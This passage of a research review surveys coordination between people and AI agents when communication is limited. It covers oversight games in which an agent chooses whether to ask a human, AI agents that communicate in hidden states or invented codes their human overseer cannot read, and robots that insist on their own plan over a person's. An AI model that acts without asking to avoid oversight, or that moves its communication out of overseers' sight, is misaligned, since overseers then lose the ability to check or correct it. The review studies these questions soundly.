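| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should approve only on version 2.0, and the average score is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, because the person can then infer from the question that the code is new. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even though the person shares its goal and makes no errors of reasoning.

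One bit of communication would raise the average score to 2, the highest possible, whichever partner sends it. The partner who receives the bit can then make every decision. The person can do so if the assistant reports the type of code, and the assistant can if the person reports the version.

Garber and colleagues prove that this holds in general: a partner who receives everything the other has observed can decide alone without loss. Between the extremes, more bandwidth never lowers the best achievable score, but it can make the assistant defer less. In some of their games, giving the assistant one more possible message changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring. More bandwidth therefore doesn't reliably increase human control, even when it helps the team.

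### The Oversight Game

The off-switch models cover a single decision. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025, presented at ICML 2026) extends them to a long series of decisions. It adds a layer around a trained agent without changing the agent itself. At each step, the agent has a proposed action and chooses to *play* (carry it out) or to *ask*, while the human simultaneously chooses to *trust* or to *oversee*.

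| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The action goes ahead | The human can replace the action or shut the agent down |

In Overman and Bayati's model, the human can't override an agent that acts without asking. They chose this rule to represent settings where forced intervention is infeasible or too expensive. The human has control only when the agent asks, so safety depends on the agent's willingness to ask.

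Their main theorem concerns an agent that switches from asking to playing in one situation. If the switch raises the agent's expected reward, it cannot lower the human's, as long as two conditions hold. First, the game must be a *Markov potential game*, in which a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's own expected reward whenever that player alone changes strategy. Second, under the "ask-burden" condition, the part of the human's reward that lies outside the potential must not fall when the agent asks less. A switch that benefits the agent can't lower the potential, so the human's reward, which is the sum of the potential and this other part, can't fall either.

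Giving both players the same reward satisfies both conditions, but it makes the theorem nearly trivial, since anything that benefits one player then benefits the other by definition. The main difficulty is writing a reward that captures what the human cares about. Overman and Bayati also bound the human's loss when each player's reward differs from the shared one by up to κ per step. The loss is at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to the next step's reward relative to the current one. With κ at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, the bound is 40 points, four times what their gridworld agent originally earned for reaching its goal.

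In the paper's model, the players share a reward that consists mainly of penalties for unsafe actions, for asking and for overseeing. The paper proves that if any joint strategy avoids every unsafe action, then one such strategy uses the least oversight of all the safe ones, and neither player can improve on it by changing only their own strategy while staying safe.

The agent and the human can still settle on an unsafe outcome. In the gridworld, the penalty is 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. When playing is certain to be unsafe, asking and overseeing together bring a penalty of only 0.2. But if the human trusts, asking adds 0.1 to the penalty without preventing the unsafe action, and the same is true of overseeing if the agent plays. Playing and trusting is therefore a second equilibrium. The convergence theorem that Overman and Bayati cite guarantees only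 that independent learners reach an equilibrium, not that they reach the safe one. The second equilibrium would disappear if the human could see the question before choosing, which requires a link fast enough to deliver it.

The learners found the safe equilibrium in both tests. In the first, an agent had learned efficient routes through a grid before the researchers added lava at three places along them. The simulated overseer could recognize lava but had no information about the goal, so it replaced dangerous moves with random safe ones. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and the players' rates of asking and overseeing fell from around 50% to 28%.

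The second test used two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one as the agent and the other as its human overseer. They trained on 114 office and household tasks with incomplete instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, and the researchers tested them on 30 others. At risky steps, the agent asked 99.4% of the time and the overseer stepped in 99.8% of the time. At safe steps, the figures were 3.9% and 2.7%. These results show that two models can learn to coordinate without exchanging any other messages. They are weak evidence about people, because no person took part and the tasks' rules made every risky step safe once the agent asked and the overseer stepped in.

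*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes another way oversight can fail when the two players have different information. A warehouse robot detects a broken bracket that makes a fast grab dangerous. The operator can't see it and estimates a 30% chance of a hazard. A safe grab gains 430 points and a hazardous one loses 840, so the operator expects an average gain of 49 and would trust the robot even if it asked. Asking would lose 100 points without changing the operator's decision, so the robot grabs without asking. If they had agreed beforehand that a question means danger, the operator would have stopped the grab, and the team would score 96 points more on average than if the robot never asked.

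### Cheap talk between partners with different goals

A prior agreement of this kind works because the robot and the operator want the same thing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses communication when interests differ. An informed sender transmits a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The paper shows that the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The more their interests diverge, the fewer ranges the sender can credibly report.

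A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the usual example, in which the sender has a fixed bias and both sides' losses grow with the square of the error. Suppose a robot knows how long a floor will take to search, and every value from 0 to 100 minutes is equally likely. The officer wants to allot exactly the time needed, but a flaw in the robot's scoring makes its ideal allotment 10 minutes longer. If the officer believed exact reports, the robot would do best by adding 10 minutes to each, so the officer can't believe them.

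Two messages can still be informative, with "short" meaning anything under 30 minutes and "long" anything above. The officer responds with the middle of the range, either 15 or 65 minutes. When the floor needs exactly 30 minutes, the robot's ideal is 40, which is 25 minutes from both answers, so it gains nothing by misreporting. Three messages can be informative with a bias of 5 minutes, and seven with a bias of 1 minute. If the bias is 25 minutes or more, the officer learns nothing.

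Seven messages carry less than 3 bits, and a faster radio doesn't add any more messages. Conflicting goals therefore restrict communication much as a poor link does, but improving the link doesn't remove the restriction. Shared goals don't guarantee useful communication either. According to the version of the theorem in Columbia University's lecture slides, every cheap-talk game also has less informative equilibria, including one in which the receiver ignores every message.

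### Wrong, tired and late answers

The rule that waiting is never worse fails if the human can make mistakes, because a sufficiently confident robot then does better alone. The underlying comparison between the two error rates still applies. Overman and Bayati's safety guarantee is more fragile because it requires a joint strategy with no chance of an unsafe action. If the overseer misses one hazard in a hundred and the agent can't avoid the hazard, no such strategy exists. With the gridworld's penalties, oversight would still be worthwhile because it would cut the expected loss at a certain hazard from 50 to 0.7.

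Tiredness changes the advice more, because each question makes later answers worse. The plain-language summary of *The Oversight Game* warns that people who are asked too many questions will stop giving useful answers, but the model gives every question the same penalty. In the door example, suppose the officer's error rate starts at 5% and rises by two percentage points after each question. The robot is 80% sure at the first ten doors and 60% sure at the last five. Asking at all fifteen doors gains 11.5 points, while asking only at the last five gains 15.5. An agent that weighs each question separately will ask too often. Usage records are needed to find out how people's approvals actually change with the number of requests.

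Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person who is only sometimes available. An agent can search its records for the missing information, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. It can also withdraw a question if a search succeeds first. Having other work can make it better to ask early, because the agent can continue while it waits and a late answer does little harm.

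Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. If there is a 60% chance that the records contain a floor plan, and each search finds an existing plan half the time, the first search has a 30% chance of success. After three failures, the fourth has only about an 8% chance.

Wang and colleagues show that no rule that treats each agent separately is always optimal, since one agent's question delays the others. They propose a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it reduced total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask. The person in their model always answers correctly, however many questions came before, so the policy accounts for delayed answers but not for mistakes caused by fatigue.

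## Simulations of AI agents that pay for each message

As a team grows, the messages between agents soon outnumber those to and from the person they work with. The officer has four links to the four robots, which have six links among themselves. With ten robots, there would be 10 links to the officer and 45 among the robots. The officer can't follow most of the messages between robots, and their form determines what the officer could read if something went wrong, so simulations without people matter even to a team with a human leader.

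Agents may also send messages without being asked. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) gave 13 language-model agents a shared message board without telling them to use it. Stronger models tended to post more. Among OpenAI's models, the average rose from zero messages per run for Luna to about 35 for Astra. But ability does not fully explain the differences between models. Argon did only slightly better than Fable when working alone, yet it sent about 29 messages per run, while Fable sent about 5.

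### Putting a price on messages

Most software for teams of language-model agents treats messages as if they took no time or resources. *Communication to Completion* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulated software teams of 5 to 17 agents whose communication used up working time: 3 minutes for a chat message, 9 minutes plus drafting time for an email, and 30 minutes for a meeting. Each agent began with an understanding score of 0.3, which messages could raise to 1. An hour of work produced progress equal to the agent's score.

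On a complex task, agents that weighed the penalty for each message spent 7.02 hours communicating and finished in 24.75 hours. Agents that could message without delay spent 14.55 hours communicating and finished in 28 hours. Agents that communicated on a fixed schedule took 36.25 hours, longer than the 33.5 hours taken by agents that never communicated. These times depend on the simulation's rule for how understanding affects speed, so they don't predict how long a real team would take. Most messages went through the manager, which suggests that a person in that position could see much of the communication but might also delay it.

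*Cost-Effective Communication* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which agents compete for the right to speak. Each agent drafts a message, and a trained network predicts how much the team would gain from it. The system subtracts the round's average from this prediction, scales the difference, and divides it by the message's length in tokens, the words and parts of words that language models process. The result is the agent's bid, with negative values set to zero.

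An auctioneer then picks the set of messages with the highest total bid that fits within the round's token budget. Each winner pays the amount by which its message reduced the other agents' total. Training subtracts this payment from the agent's reward, so the agent learns not to crowd out better messages. The bid also determines whether an agent sends full text (top third of the bid range), a summary (middle third), keywords (lowest third), or nothing (a bid of zero).

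Suppose the budget is 100 tokens. One robot has a 100-token description of a crack in the east stairs, with a scaled value of 1.2, and another has a 10-token position report with a scaled value of 0.6. Their bids are 0.012 and 0.06. If both messages go to auction at full length, the second robot wins and pays 0.012, even though the first robot's message is worth more. A longer message gets a lower bid and uses more of the budget, so a long warning is likely to be sent as keywords or not at all.

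Fan and colleagues tested the auction with a GPT-4 model from 2023, splitting the facts needed for each problem among several agents. On a set of school mathematics problems, the agents reached 96.2% accuracy using 6.2 million tokens, while agents that debated their answers reached 90.2% using 22 million. A rival method that removes links between agents reached 95.8% using 7.5 million, so the auction itself added only a little.

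Removing the message penalty from the training reward nearly doubled average token use across two sets of problems and lowered accuracy on the mathematics set to 88.3%. In Pynadath and Tambe's model, sharing everything can't hurt a team when messages carry no penalty. That model assumes ideal readers, but extra text seems to make language models perform worse.

The agents also adapted to their budget. On a test of general knowledge, they stayed silent 33% to 40% of the time with a budget of 100,000 tokens, and 3% to 6% of the time with a million. The 3% to 6% range is hard to reconcile with the published formula, which gives every below-average message a bid of zero and so should silence at least one agent in almost every round. *TodyComm* (Fan, Tognoli and colleagues, 2026) limits the links between agents instead of the number of words, using a trained network to choose which agents may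 send messages to which others in each round.

### Sending only the action, state and result

An auction limits how much agents send, but a short message can still leave out what the receiver needs. In *What Should Agents Say?*, Huang, Wu and Zhang (2026) compared five common ways for agents to pass on information and found that none was best in every case: forwarding everything, answering concisely, passing only the conclusion, writing a brief summary, and passing only the work product, such as a plan.

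Sending only conclusions worked fairly well in a fixed sequence of planner, critic, refiner and solver, where each agent could infer what to do with the previous agent's output from that agent's position. It worked much less well between two partners who each held half the evidence. For these partners, sending only the work product often gave the best answers, but it used about three times as many tokens because they lost the cues they needed to know when to stop.

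Huang and colleagues then built a filter called PACT. An agent reasons privately for as long as it needs. Before its output enters the shared history, PACT reduces it to three fields:

- *Action* is what the agent has done or what the next agent should do, such as "Robot 3 should take the ramp."
- *State* is the evidence behind it, such as "Camera shows a crack across the third step."
- *Result* is what others can reuse, such as "East stairs unsafe."

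Later agents don't have to reread the rest on every turn. With a 32-billion-parameter model, two partners using PACT scored 61.5 out of 100 on questions that required both halves of the evidence, and used 4,821 tokens per question. Partners who shared their full text scored 50.1 and used 8,857 tokens. In the four-agent sequence, PACT matched the average accuracy of a debate (73.7% against 73.6%) and used a fifth of the tokens, but the debate did better on one of two difficult mathematics contests.

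All three fields contributed. In a test with a smaller model, removing the state lowered the score from 69.9 to 65.2. Sending only the result lowered it to 64.3 and raised total token use by 12.9%, even though the format was shorter.

PACT also worked in two existing coding programs, which used a 14-billion-parameter model to try to fix 500 real software problems. With PACT, one program fixed 115 problems instead of 97. The other fixed 121 instead of 128 but read half as many tokens. The model was far weaker than the best current coding agents, so the savings may differ for them.

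A PACT record would suit the officer's radio because it is short, uses ordinary words and includes evidence. However, it omits the alternatives the robot rejected, and the evidence it gives may not be what drove the robot's decision.

### A guide that learns to say less

A partner that can act alone should need fewer messages. In *Learning Communication Policies for Different Follower Behaviors in a Collaborative Reference Game*, Sadler, Hakimov and Schlangen (2024) tested this with a puzzle in which a guide sees the whole board and knows which piece to pick up. The follower sees only the area around its gripper and can move but can't reply. At each of up to 30 steps, the guide can stay silent (no effort), say yes or no (1 point of effort), give a direction (1.1) or describe the piece (1.2). The guide's reward rises with success and falls with effort and time.

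A hand-written program played the follower. The cautious version waited when its plan ran out and picked up a piece only when told to. The eager version kept looking for matching pieces and picked one up without being told to.

| | Cautious follower | Eager follower |
|---|---|---|
| Guide's effort per game | 10.72 | 8.72 |
| Steps in which the guide stayed silent | 27% | 34% |
| Games that ended with the right piece | 94% | 91% |

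A guide that described the piece at every step did worse than one that learned when to speak. It succeeded in 75% of games with the eager follower but in none with the cautious one, which kept waiting for the instruction to take the piece.

The effect of autonomy was less consistent than the averages suggest. Sadler and colleagues tested six levels of follower confidence, and at two of them the guide worked harder with the eager follower. Another level had a very large gap in the other direction (14.63 against 6.15), and without it the average difference shrinks from 2.0 points to about 0.7. Each follower also had its own separately trained guide, so no guide had to work out during a game how independent its partner was.

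### Messages that people cannot read

A person could follow the puzzle game because the guide's messages came from English templates. Sadler and colleagues used a hand-written follower partly to stop two learning agents from settling on a private code. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that agents can develop such codes when they learn to communicate by maximizing their reward. Nothing in that reward makes the code understandable to people.

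Language models can also communicate without symbols. Before choosing each word, a model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), the sender passes on its hidden states, a small network rescales them, and the receiver takes them as input in place of words.

*Beyond tokens* (2026), a review of such methods, estimates that these messages carry 1,000 to 10,000 times as much information per step as text. One token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each can hold about 65,500 bits, though the receiver may use very little of that capacity.

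A higher task score is weak evidence that the agents told each other anything useful. One way to test whether a message's content helped is to give the receiver a message from a different problem. If the receiver does just as well, the original content wasn't what helped. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) uses swaps of this kind to separate the effect of a message's specific content from the effect of receiving any message. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) found that similar overall scores can hide opposing effects, and that the value of the content varies widely between models and tasks.

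The agents gain extra capacity, but third parties can no longer read the exchange, as *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) points out. *LatentLens* (2026) warns that errors can also spread between agents without leaving a written trace. If one robot mistakes a shadow for an open doorway and sends its hidden state to the others, the officer will find no sentence about a doorway in the log.

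### The price of keeping messages readable

In *HyLaT* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents sent the explanation in each message as hidden states and the conclusion as text. Three agents discussed each question over two rounds, using versions of the same one-billion-parameter model.

| Form of message | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Time per question | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
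| Text only | 58.4% | 505 | 5.5 seconds | Explanations and conclusions |
| Hidden states and text | 57.8% | 72 | 1.5 seconds | Conclusions in both rounds |
| Hidden states until the last round | 56.2% | 57 | 0.7 seconds | Final answers |

Putting every conclusion into words took only 15 more tokens than showing the final answers alone. Keeping the explanations readable as well took another 433 tokens and raised accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. When PACT's agents left out their evidence, their scores fell, which gave designers a practical reason to restore it. In HyLaT, the other agents still receive the evidence as numbers and only the person goes without it, so designers could overlook the human reader.

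Another approach is to compress the language itself. In *When LLMs Develop Languages*, Pei, Huang and Wang (2026) had language models invent sets of symbols with rules for using them. The models tried each set on new problems, kept the ones that gave correct answers in few tokens, and revised them for the next round. With the best sets, models generated three to six times fewer tokens than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, with similar accuracy. This count excludes the instructions a model must read to use the symbols. Those instructions are written as text, so a person could in principle use them to decode a message, but the selection process did not reward sets that were easy to understand.

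Researchers can also teach agents human language from the start. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) describes work by Toquebiau and colleagues, who trained agents to describe what they observed in a human-defined language. These agents worked better with new partners and with people than agents that had developed their own codes did. Unlike letting agents develop a private code, this method requires descriptions for them to learn from.

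People may also be able to interpret a code after agents have learned it. *Interpretable Emergent Language Using Inter-Agent Transformers* (2025) reports that, in a small simulated rescue task, agents using a code it calls human-understandable saved 65% of survivors, against 34% for the comparison method. With one obstacle, the figures were 39% and 32%. These figures don't measure how well people understand the code, which an officer would still need to learn before the mission.

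### Simulated people on the team

In *CollabSim*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) had language models play four games that researchers had designed for human teams. To restrict bandwidth, they allowed one message per minute in a trading game and one per five actions in an investment game. They capped messages at 15 words in a group decision and at 6 words in a game where a guide describes a route for a follower to draw.

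The paper concludes that limited bandwidth generally reduces cooperation, but its results are mixed. It reports that cooperation in the investment game fell for all four models, but as basic agents, two of the models never cooperated even without the limit. Among agents given advice from teamwork research, one model's cooperation rose from 56.8% to 83.1%.

In the route game, basic agents running on GPT-5.5 sent 43 messages instead of 12 under the six-word limit, with about the same accuracy (0.55 against 0.52). Letting the guide see the follower's drawing raised their accuracy to 0.98. The same view lowered the accuracy of basic agents running on Qwen3.6 from 0.52 to 0.23, so partners don't always benefit from seeing more. Every accuracy score in the group decision is a multiple of one third, as a single session with three agents would produce, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

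*Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) reports 1,482 sessions in which an AI agent analysed archaeological data alone or with one or two simulated people. One person specialized in data and the other in interpreting the question. The agent scored 0.71 alone, 0.69 or 0.68 with one collaborator, and 0.63 with both.

Useful advice often did not change the agent's answer. In one session, the agent had to find the century in which copper use first peaked. The data specialist asked for broader evidence, but nothing required the agent to act on the request, and it answered the 9th century BCE instead of the 35th.

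Kotalwar and colleagues then added two structures. Before starting, the team wrote a shared record of who knew what, who was responsible for what, and what evidence the answer needed. The team also chose which actions required approval and who would give it, and the system blocked those actions until that participant agreed.

| Agent with two simulated people | Score | Messages per session |
|---|---|---|
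| No added structure | 0.63 | 6.1 |
| Shared memory only | 0.69 | 15 |
| Approval gates only, assigned in advance | 0.64 | 6.5 |
| Shared memory and gates chosen by the team | 0.76 | 18 |

The standard errors are 0.05 to 0.06, so the gain over the unstructured team is clearer than the gain over the agent working alone. The best arrangement also tripled the number of messages. The simulated workspace could handle that, but a weak radio link might not. A team could write the shared record before the robots go in, while communication is still easy, and save the radio for approvals.

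A simulated person does not tire, misread or ignore messages as people do. This matters especially for approval gates, which work only if the approver examines each request. The participants in Kotalwar and colleagues' sessions also all ran on the same language model, so they probably shared much of their vocabulary and many of their assumptions from the start. The officer and the robots would have to build that common ground.

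## Experiments in which people and AI agents cannot talk

In another group of experiments, real people work with an AI agent and neither side can say anything, whereas the simulated people in Kotalwar and colleagues' sessions could write to the agent. Each partner sees what the other does and must infer the rest, like the firefighter and the robot that had to lift a slab from the same side. The tasks are short games in which a mistake loses only points.

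Many of these experiments test *zero-shot coordination*, which means working well with a new partner without practicing together. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) limits the term to partners who have never met but were trained with the same method, and calls play with people "ad-hoc teamplay". The distinction matters because a person has not been through the agent's training.

### Cooking with a stranger

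The usual test is a research version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks in a small kitchen put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and serve the soup. They can block each other, and in some kitchens neither can finish a soup alone. In the standard version the cooks can only move and handle objects, though some later experiments add language.

Early agents learned by *self-play*, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. Both copies might learn to walk clockwise around a central counter, for example. Anticlockwise would work just as well, but a person who goes that way keeps running into the agent. The agent's score with its copies doesn't reflect these collisions.

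*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) found that self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves. When paired with a simple model of human play, they did much worse than agents designed to play with that model. The pattern was the same, but weaker, with real people. The agents designed for the human model did better mainly because they adapted to the person.

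These early agents could fail completely when a person did something unusual. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that when people left plates on several counters in the simplest kitchen, the agents often stood in a corner or repeatedly put an onion down and picked it up again. They did this even though they had already learned every step needed to make more soup.

The main remedy has been to train agents with many different simulated partners. Fictitious co-play, for example, includes earlier, less skilled versions of those partners. But the partners must also reflect people's different preferences. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), all the training partners had learned to make onion soup because it was the most efficient way to score. An agent trained with them ruined the plan of a person who wanted to make tomato soup.

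Results with people have since improved. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people tried agents in a ring-shaped kitchen, and people scored higher on average with one of the agents than with an expert human partner. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) tested an agent that infers its partner's strategy during play. With 119 participants, it scored higher than two earlier kinds of agent, and people found it more trustworthy than one of them. The researchers slowed the agents to the pace of an average player, so speed doesn't explain the higher scores.

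Agents can still depend heavily on the kitchen they trained in. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) found that agents trained in a single kitchen failed in 100 new ones, even with AI partners. Its own agent, trained with varied partners and kitchens, did better. An officer's robots would also have to work in a new building and with a new partner at the same time.

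### The team-steering study

Nearly all these experiments pair one person with one agent. In May 2026, Sheng and Paleja reported an experiment that also included teams of two people and one agent (*Beyond Partner Diversity*). They banned talking to imitate a degraded communication link.

Their agent learns to steer a team towards ways of working that score well. Training has three stages:

1. Five simulated teams learn to cook. Besides points for the task, each cook earns a bonus for actions that make a teammate more likely to take an important next step within four moves. Another bonus rewards teams for behaving differently from each other.
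2. A predictor learns to recognize the five teams from their last 20 moves. When it watches a new team, it estimates how closely that team resembles each of the five.
3. The agent practises with these teams and earns a bonus when its current team comes to resemble the more successful ones.

For example, suppose two of the teams have quality scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and the current team resembles each equally, so its estimated quality is 0.65. If ten moves later the predictor gives the better team 80% of the weight, the estimate rises to 0.8, and the agent earns a bonus proportional to the 0.15 gain. The agent therefore learns to influence its partners as well as to fit in with them.

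Thirty people aged 20 to 35 took part. Ten played one-on-one with an agent, and the other 20 formed ten pairs that each played with an agent. Every team played in three kitchens with three agents: the new one and two earlier ones, MEP and GAMMA, which had trained with varied partners but without steering. A team earned 3 points for putting an onion in a pot, 5 for taking out cooked soup and 20 for serving it.

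With one person, the new agent did best in the Pipeline kitchen, where food passes through a long chain of steps. Teams there averaged 251.4 points with the new agent, 217.0 with MEP (p = 0.039) and 173.7 with GAMMA (p = 0.0039). The second p-value is at or near the lowest the test can give with ten people, so all or nearly all of them must have scored higher with the new agent than with GAMMA. With two people, the clear gain was in Forced Coordination, where cooks depend on each other for ingredients and dishes. Teams there averaged 479.1 points with the new agent, 435.1 with MEP and 423.0 with GAMMA (p = 0.035 for both comparisons).

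These are four of the study's twelve comparisons, and Sheng and Paleja report no significant gain in the other eight. With only ten teams of each size, the study could easily have missed smaller effects. It is also unclear why the advantage appeared in a different kitchen when a second person joined.

Participants rated fluency, trust, satisfaction and balance of work on five-point scales. They generally rated the new agent more favourably than the other two, but in the larger teams people trusted the other human more than the agents. Each person rated an agent once, after playing in all three kitchens, so the ratings can't show whether trust varied with the score in any one kitchen.

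The ban on talking imitated only part of a bad communication link, so the results apply best to a link that carries good pictures but no words. The game advanced only when every player had chosen a move, which kept the agents from benefiting from fast reactions but also removed any effect of latency. Players saw each move immediately. Sheng and Paleja did not control gestures or glances, and all but one of the two-person teams played in person, so the two people could have exchanged signals that the agent never received.

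Trained agents can also miss a plan that people find obvious. In the three-cook version of Pipeline, a hand-written rule for passing food down the line beat all the trained agents.

### When to insist and when to give way

In Sheng and Paleja's study, the agent steers, but the researchers did not measure how often people followed. *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation via a Bounded Memory Based Model* (Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2016) had already proposed a model of whether a person follows. In the paper, a person and a robot named HERB carry a table out of a room. The job goes better if HERB faces the door, because its sensor can detect the exit. The person doesn't know this and starts turning the table the other way.

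In the *bounded-memory adaptation model*, the person works out the robot's plan from only the last few moves. If that plan differs from their own, they switch to it with probability α, called *adaptability*. Someone with an α of 0 never switches, while someone with an α of 1 switches as soon as they see the robot persist. The robot can't observe α, so it estimates it from how the person responds.

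Suppose the robot starts by treating 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 as equally likely values for the chance that the person will switch. Its estimate of that chance is then 50%. If the person refuses, the robot can rule out 1, and low values become more likely. The estimate falls to 25%, and to about 17% after a second refusal.

Suppose also that finishing with HERB facing the door is worth 20 points, finishing the other way is worth 15, and each step of delay reduces the value by 10%.

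| Before another attempt | Chance that the person switches | Value of insisting once more | Value of giving way | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals yet | 50% | 0.9 × 17.5 = 15.75 | 15 | Insist |
| One refusal | 25% | 0.9 × 16.25 = 14.6 | 15 | Give way |

This simplifies the robot's real calculation, which looks further ahead and allows for both partners switching at once, but it shows how latency could change who leads. If the person saw the robot's move late and each attempt took two steps, insisting would be worth only 14.2 at the start, and the robot should give way immediately.

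The number of steps that the robot assumes people remember also matters. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) describes a pilot with 30 people in which the robot assumed a memory of only one step. In 23% of cases, the person and the robot kept switching to each other's plan at the same time. When people returned to their original plan, the robot wrongly treated this as adapting. The main experiment used a memory of three steps.

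That experiment had 69 participants, who pressed buttons online and watched videos of the table turning. If the partners chose opposite directions, the table stayed still and a message told the person why. The researchers encouraged people to prefer the worse direction and left out anyone who chose the better one at the start. They compared three robots:

- The fixed robot always insisted on its own plan. Everyone eventually switched, because there was no other way to finish.
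- The cross-trained robot learned the person's preference by swapping roles with them. Afterwards, 26% of people ended with the better plan.
- The mutually adaptive robot insisted until it judged that the person was unlikely to switch. With this robot, 57% ended with the better plan.

People trusted the adaptive robot more than the fixed one (p = 0.048), though they were not significantly more satisfied with it. They rated its performance and trustworthiness no worse than the cross-trained robot's. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports similar advantages over one-way adaptation when a robot moves past people and in shared control of a robot.

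These results support having a robot sometimes resist a person's first choice, at least when the robot's plan is better, as the researchers ensured it was in their design. A robot with a faulty map would use the same method to lead people towards a worse plan.

### What one spoken sentence changes

In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) then let the robot speak in the same table task. The 151 participants each worked with one of three robots, two of which could each say one kind of sentence if they judged it useful.

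| What the robot could do | People who switched to its plan | Trust compared with the silent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Move only | 60% | |
| Also say "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% | Not shown to be equivalent |
| Also say "Let's rotate the table clockwise" | 100% | Equivalent |

The gain from the command was clear, but the difference between 60% and 79% could be due to chance. A more confident version without "I think" reached 90%, which was not significantly better than 79%. Some people in each group switched before the robot spoke, so the percentages reflect the robot's overall behavior, not just the effect of the sentence.

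The command stated the direction the robot wanted, which its motion had already shown. It may have worked because it made clear that the robot was asking for something. Several people assumed the robot had a good reason, such as needing to see the doorway. The other sentence sounded like an explanation but gave no reason that anyone could check, and one participant said that "he thinks that he knows better than me". Nikolaidis and his colleagues did not test the obvious alternative of having the robot say that it couldn't see the door.

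When communication is limited, this suggests prioritizing a short instruction over a vague claim of competence. But the experiment doesn't show whether people would have resisted a wrong instruction. The paper cites an earlier experiment with a simulated fire alarm, in which people followed a guide robot even though half of them had just watched it navigate badly.

### When the only words are hints

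The card game *Hanabi* allows messages but strictly limits them. Two players build five coloured piles, each from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Players see their partner's cards but not their own. A hint points out all the partner's cards of one colour or one number, and the team has a limited supply of hints. Three wrong plays end the game.

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play three games of Hanabi with each of two agents without knowing which was which. SmartBot followed hand-written rules, while Other-Play was a learned agent trained for zero-shot coordination. The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but people preferred SmartBot, trusted it more and felt they understood it better. One person scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, yet stated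 the strongest possible preference for SmartBot.

Experienced players judged Other-Play more harshly than novices did. One participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Other-Play assumes that its partner has also trained to work with strangers, whereas people often agree on conventions before a game. Some versions had also learned private conventions, such as using a colour hint to tell the partner to discard the fifth card.

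This result concerned only two agents available in 2021, not learned agents in general. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), a larger study with 241 people and eight agents, again found that team score only weakly predicted which partners people liked. But some of the best-rated agents were learned. They were trained with off-belief learning, which discourages private codes by starting from the literal content of hints and adding interpretation in stages.

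Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how much people gain from inferring more than hints literally say. For each card played, they calculated the chance of failure from the visible cards and the literal content of the hints. Pairs of people failed 26.2 percentage points less often than this calculation predicted. With AI partners, the difference was 16.4 points.

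The failure rate also depended on the partner. Judged by the literal meaning of the hints, people took similar risks with three older agents, with predicted failure rates of 38% to 41%. They actually failed 34.4% of the time with an agent that did not choose hints by reasoning about intent, but only 14.4% with one that did. The rules for hints were the same, so a partner can make a fixed channel much more useful by choosing what to say and when.

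The size of the benefit is less certain. The human pairs came from a website whose community publishes its conventions, and two people supplied 53% of the human plays with AI partners. This kind of difference can also arise when an agent prefers to hint at playable cards, even if the partners share no convention.

### Who leads without words

When partners can't talk, they can propose a plan only by starting it and reject one only by doing something else, so the partner less willing to change often leads. Suppose that after each clash, a person switches plans half the time and a robot switches one time in ten. Regardless of whose plan is better, the pair has a 45% chance of settling on the robot's plan at the next step (0.5 × 0.9) and a 5% chance of settling on the person's (0.1 × 0.5).

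A machine can gain this advantage because of a limitation. The agent restricted to onion soup led because it couldn't recognize the person's plan, and the fixed robot led because its program had no way to yield.

People can also learn to keep to their own plan. When Nikolaidis and colleagues repeated the table task with 43 new participants, only 13% of those who had kept their own plan in the first part switched in the second. Their trust in the robot had risen, but so had their confidence in their own way of doing the task.

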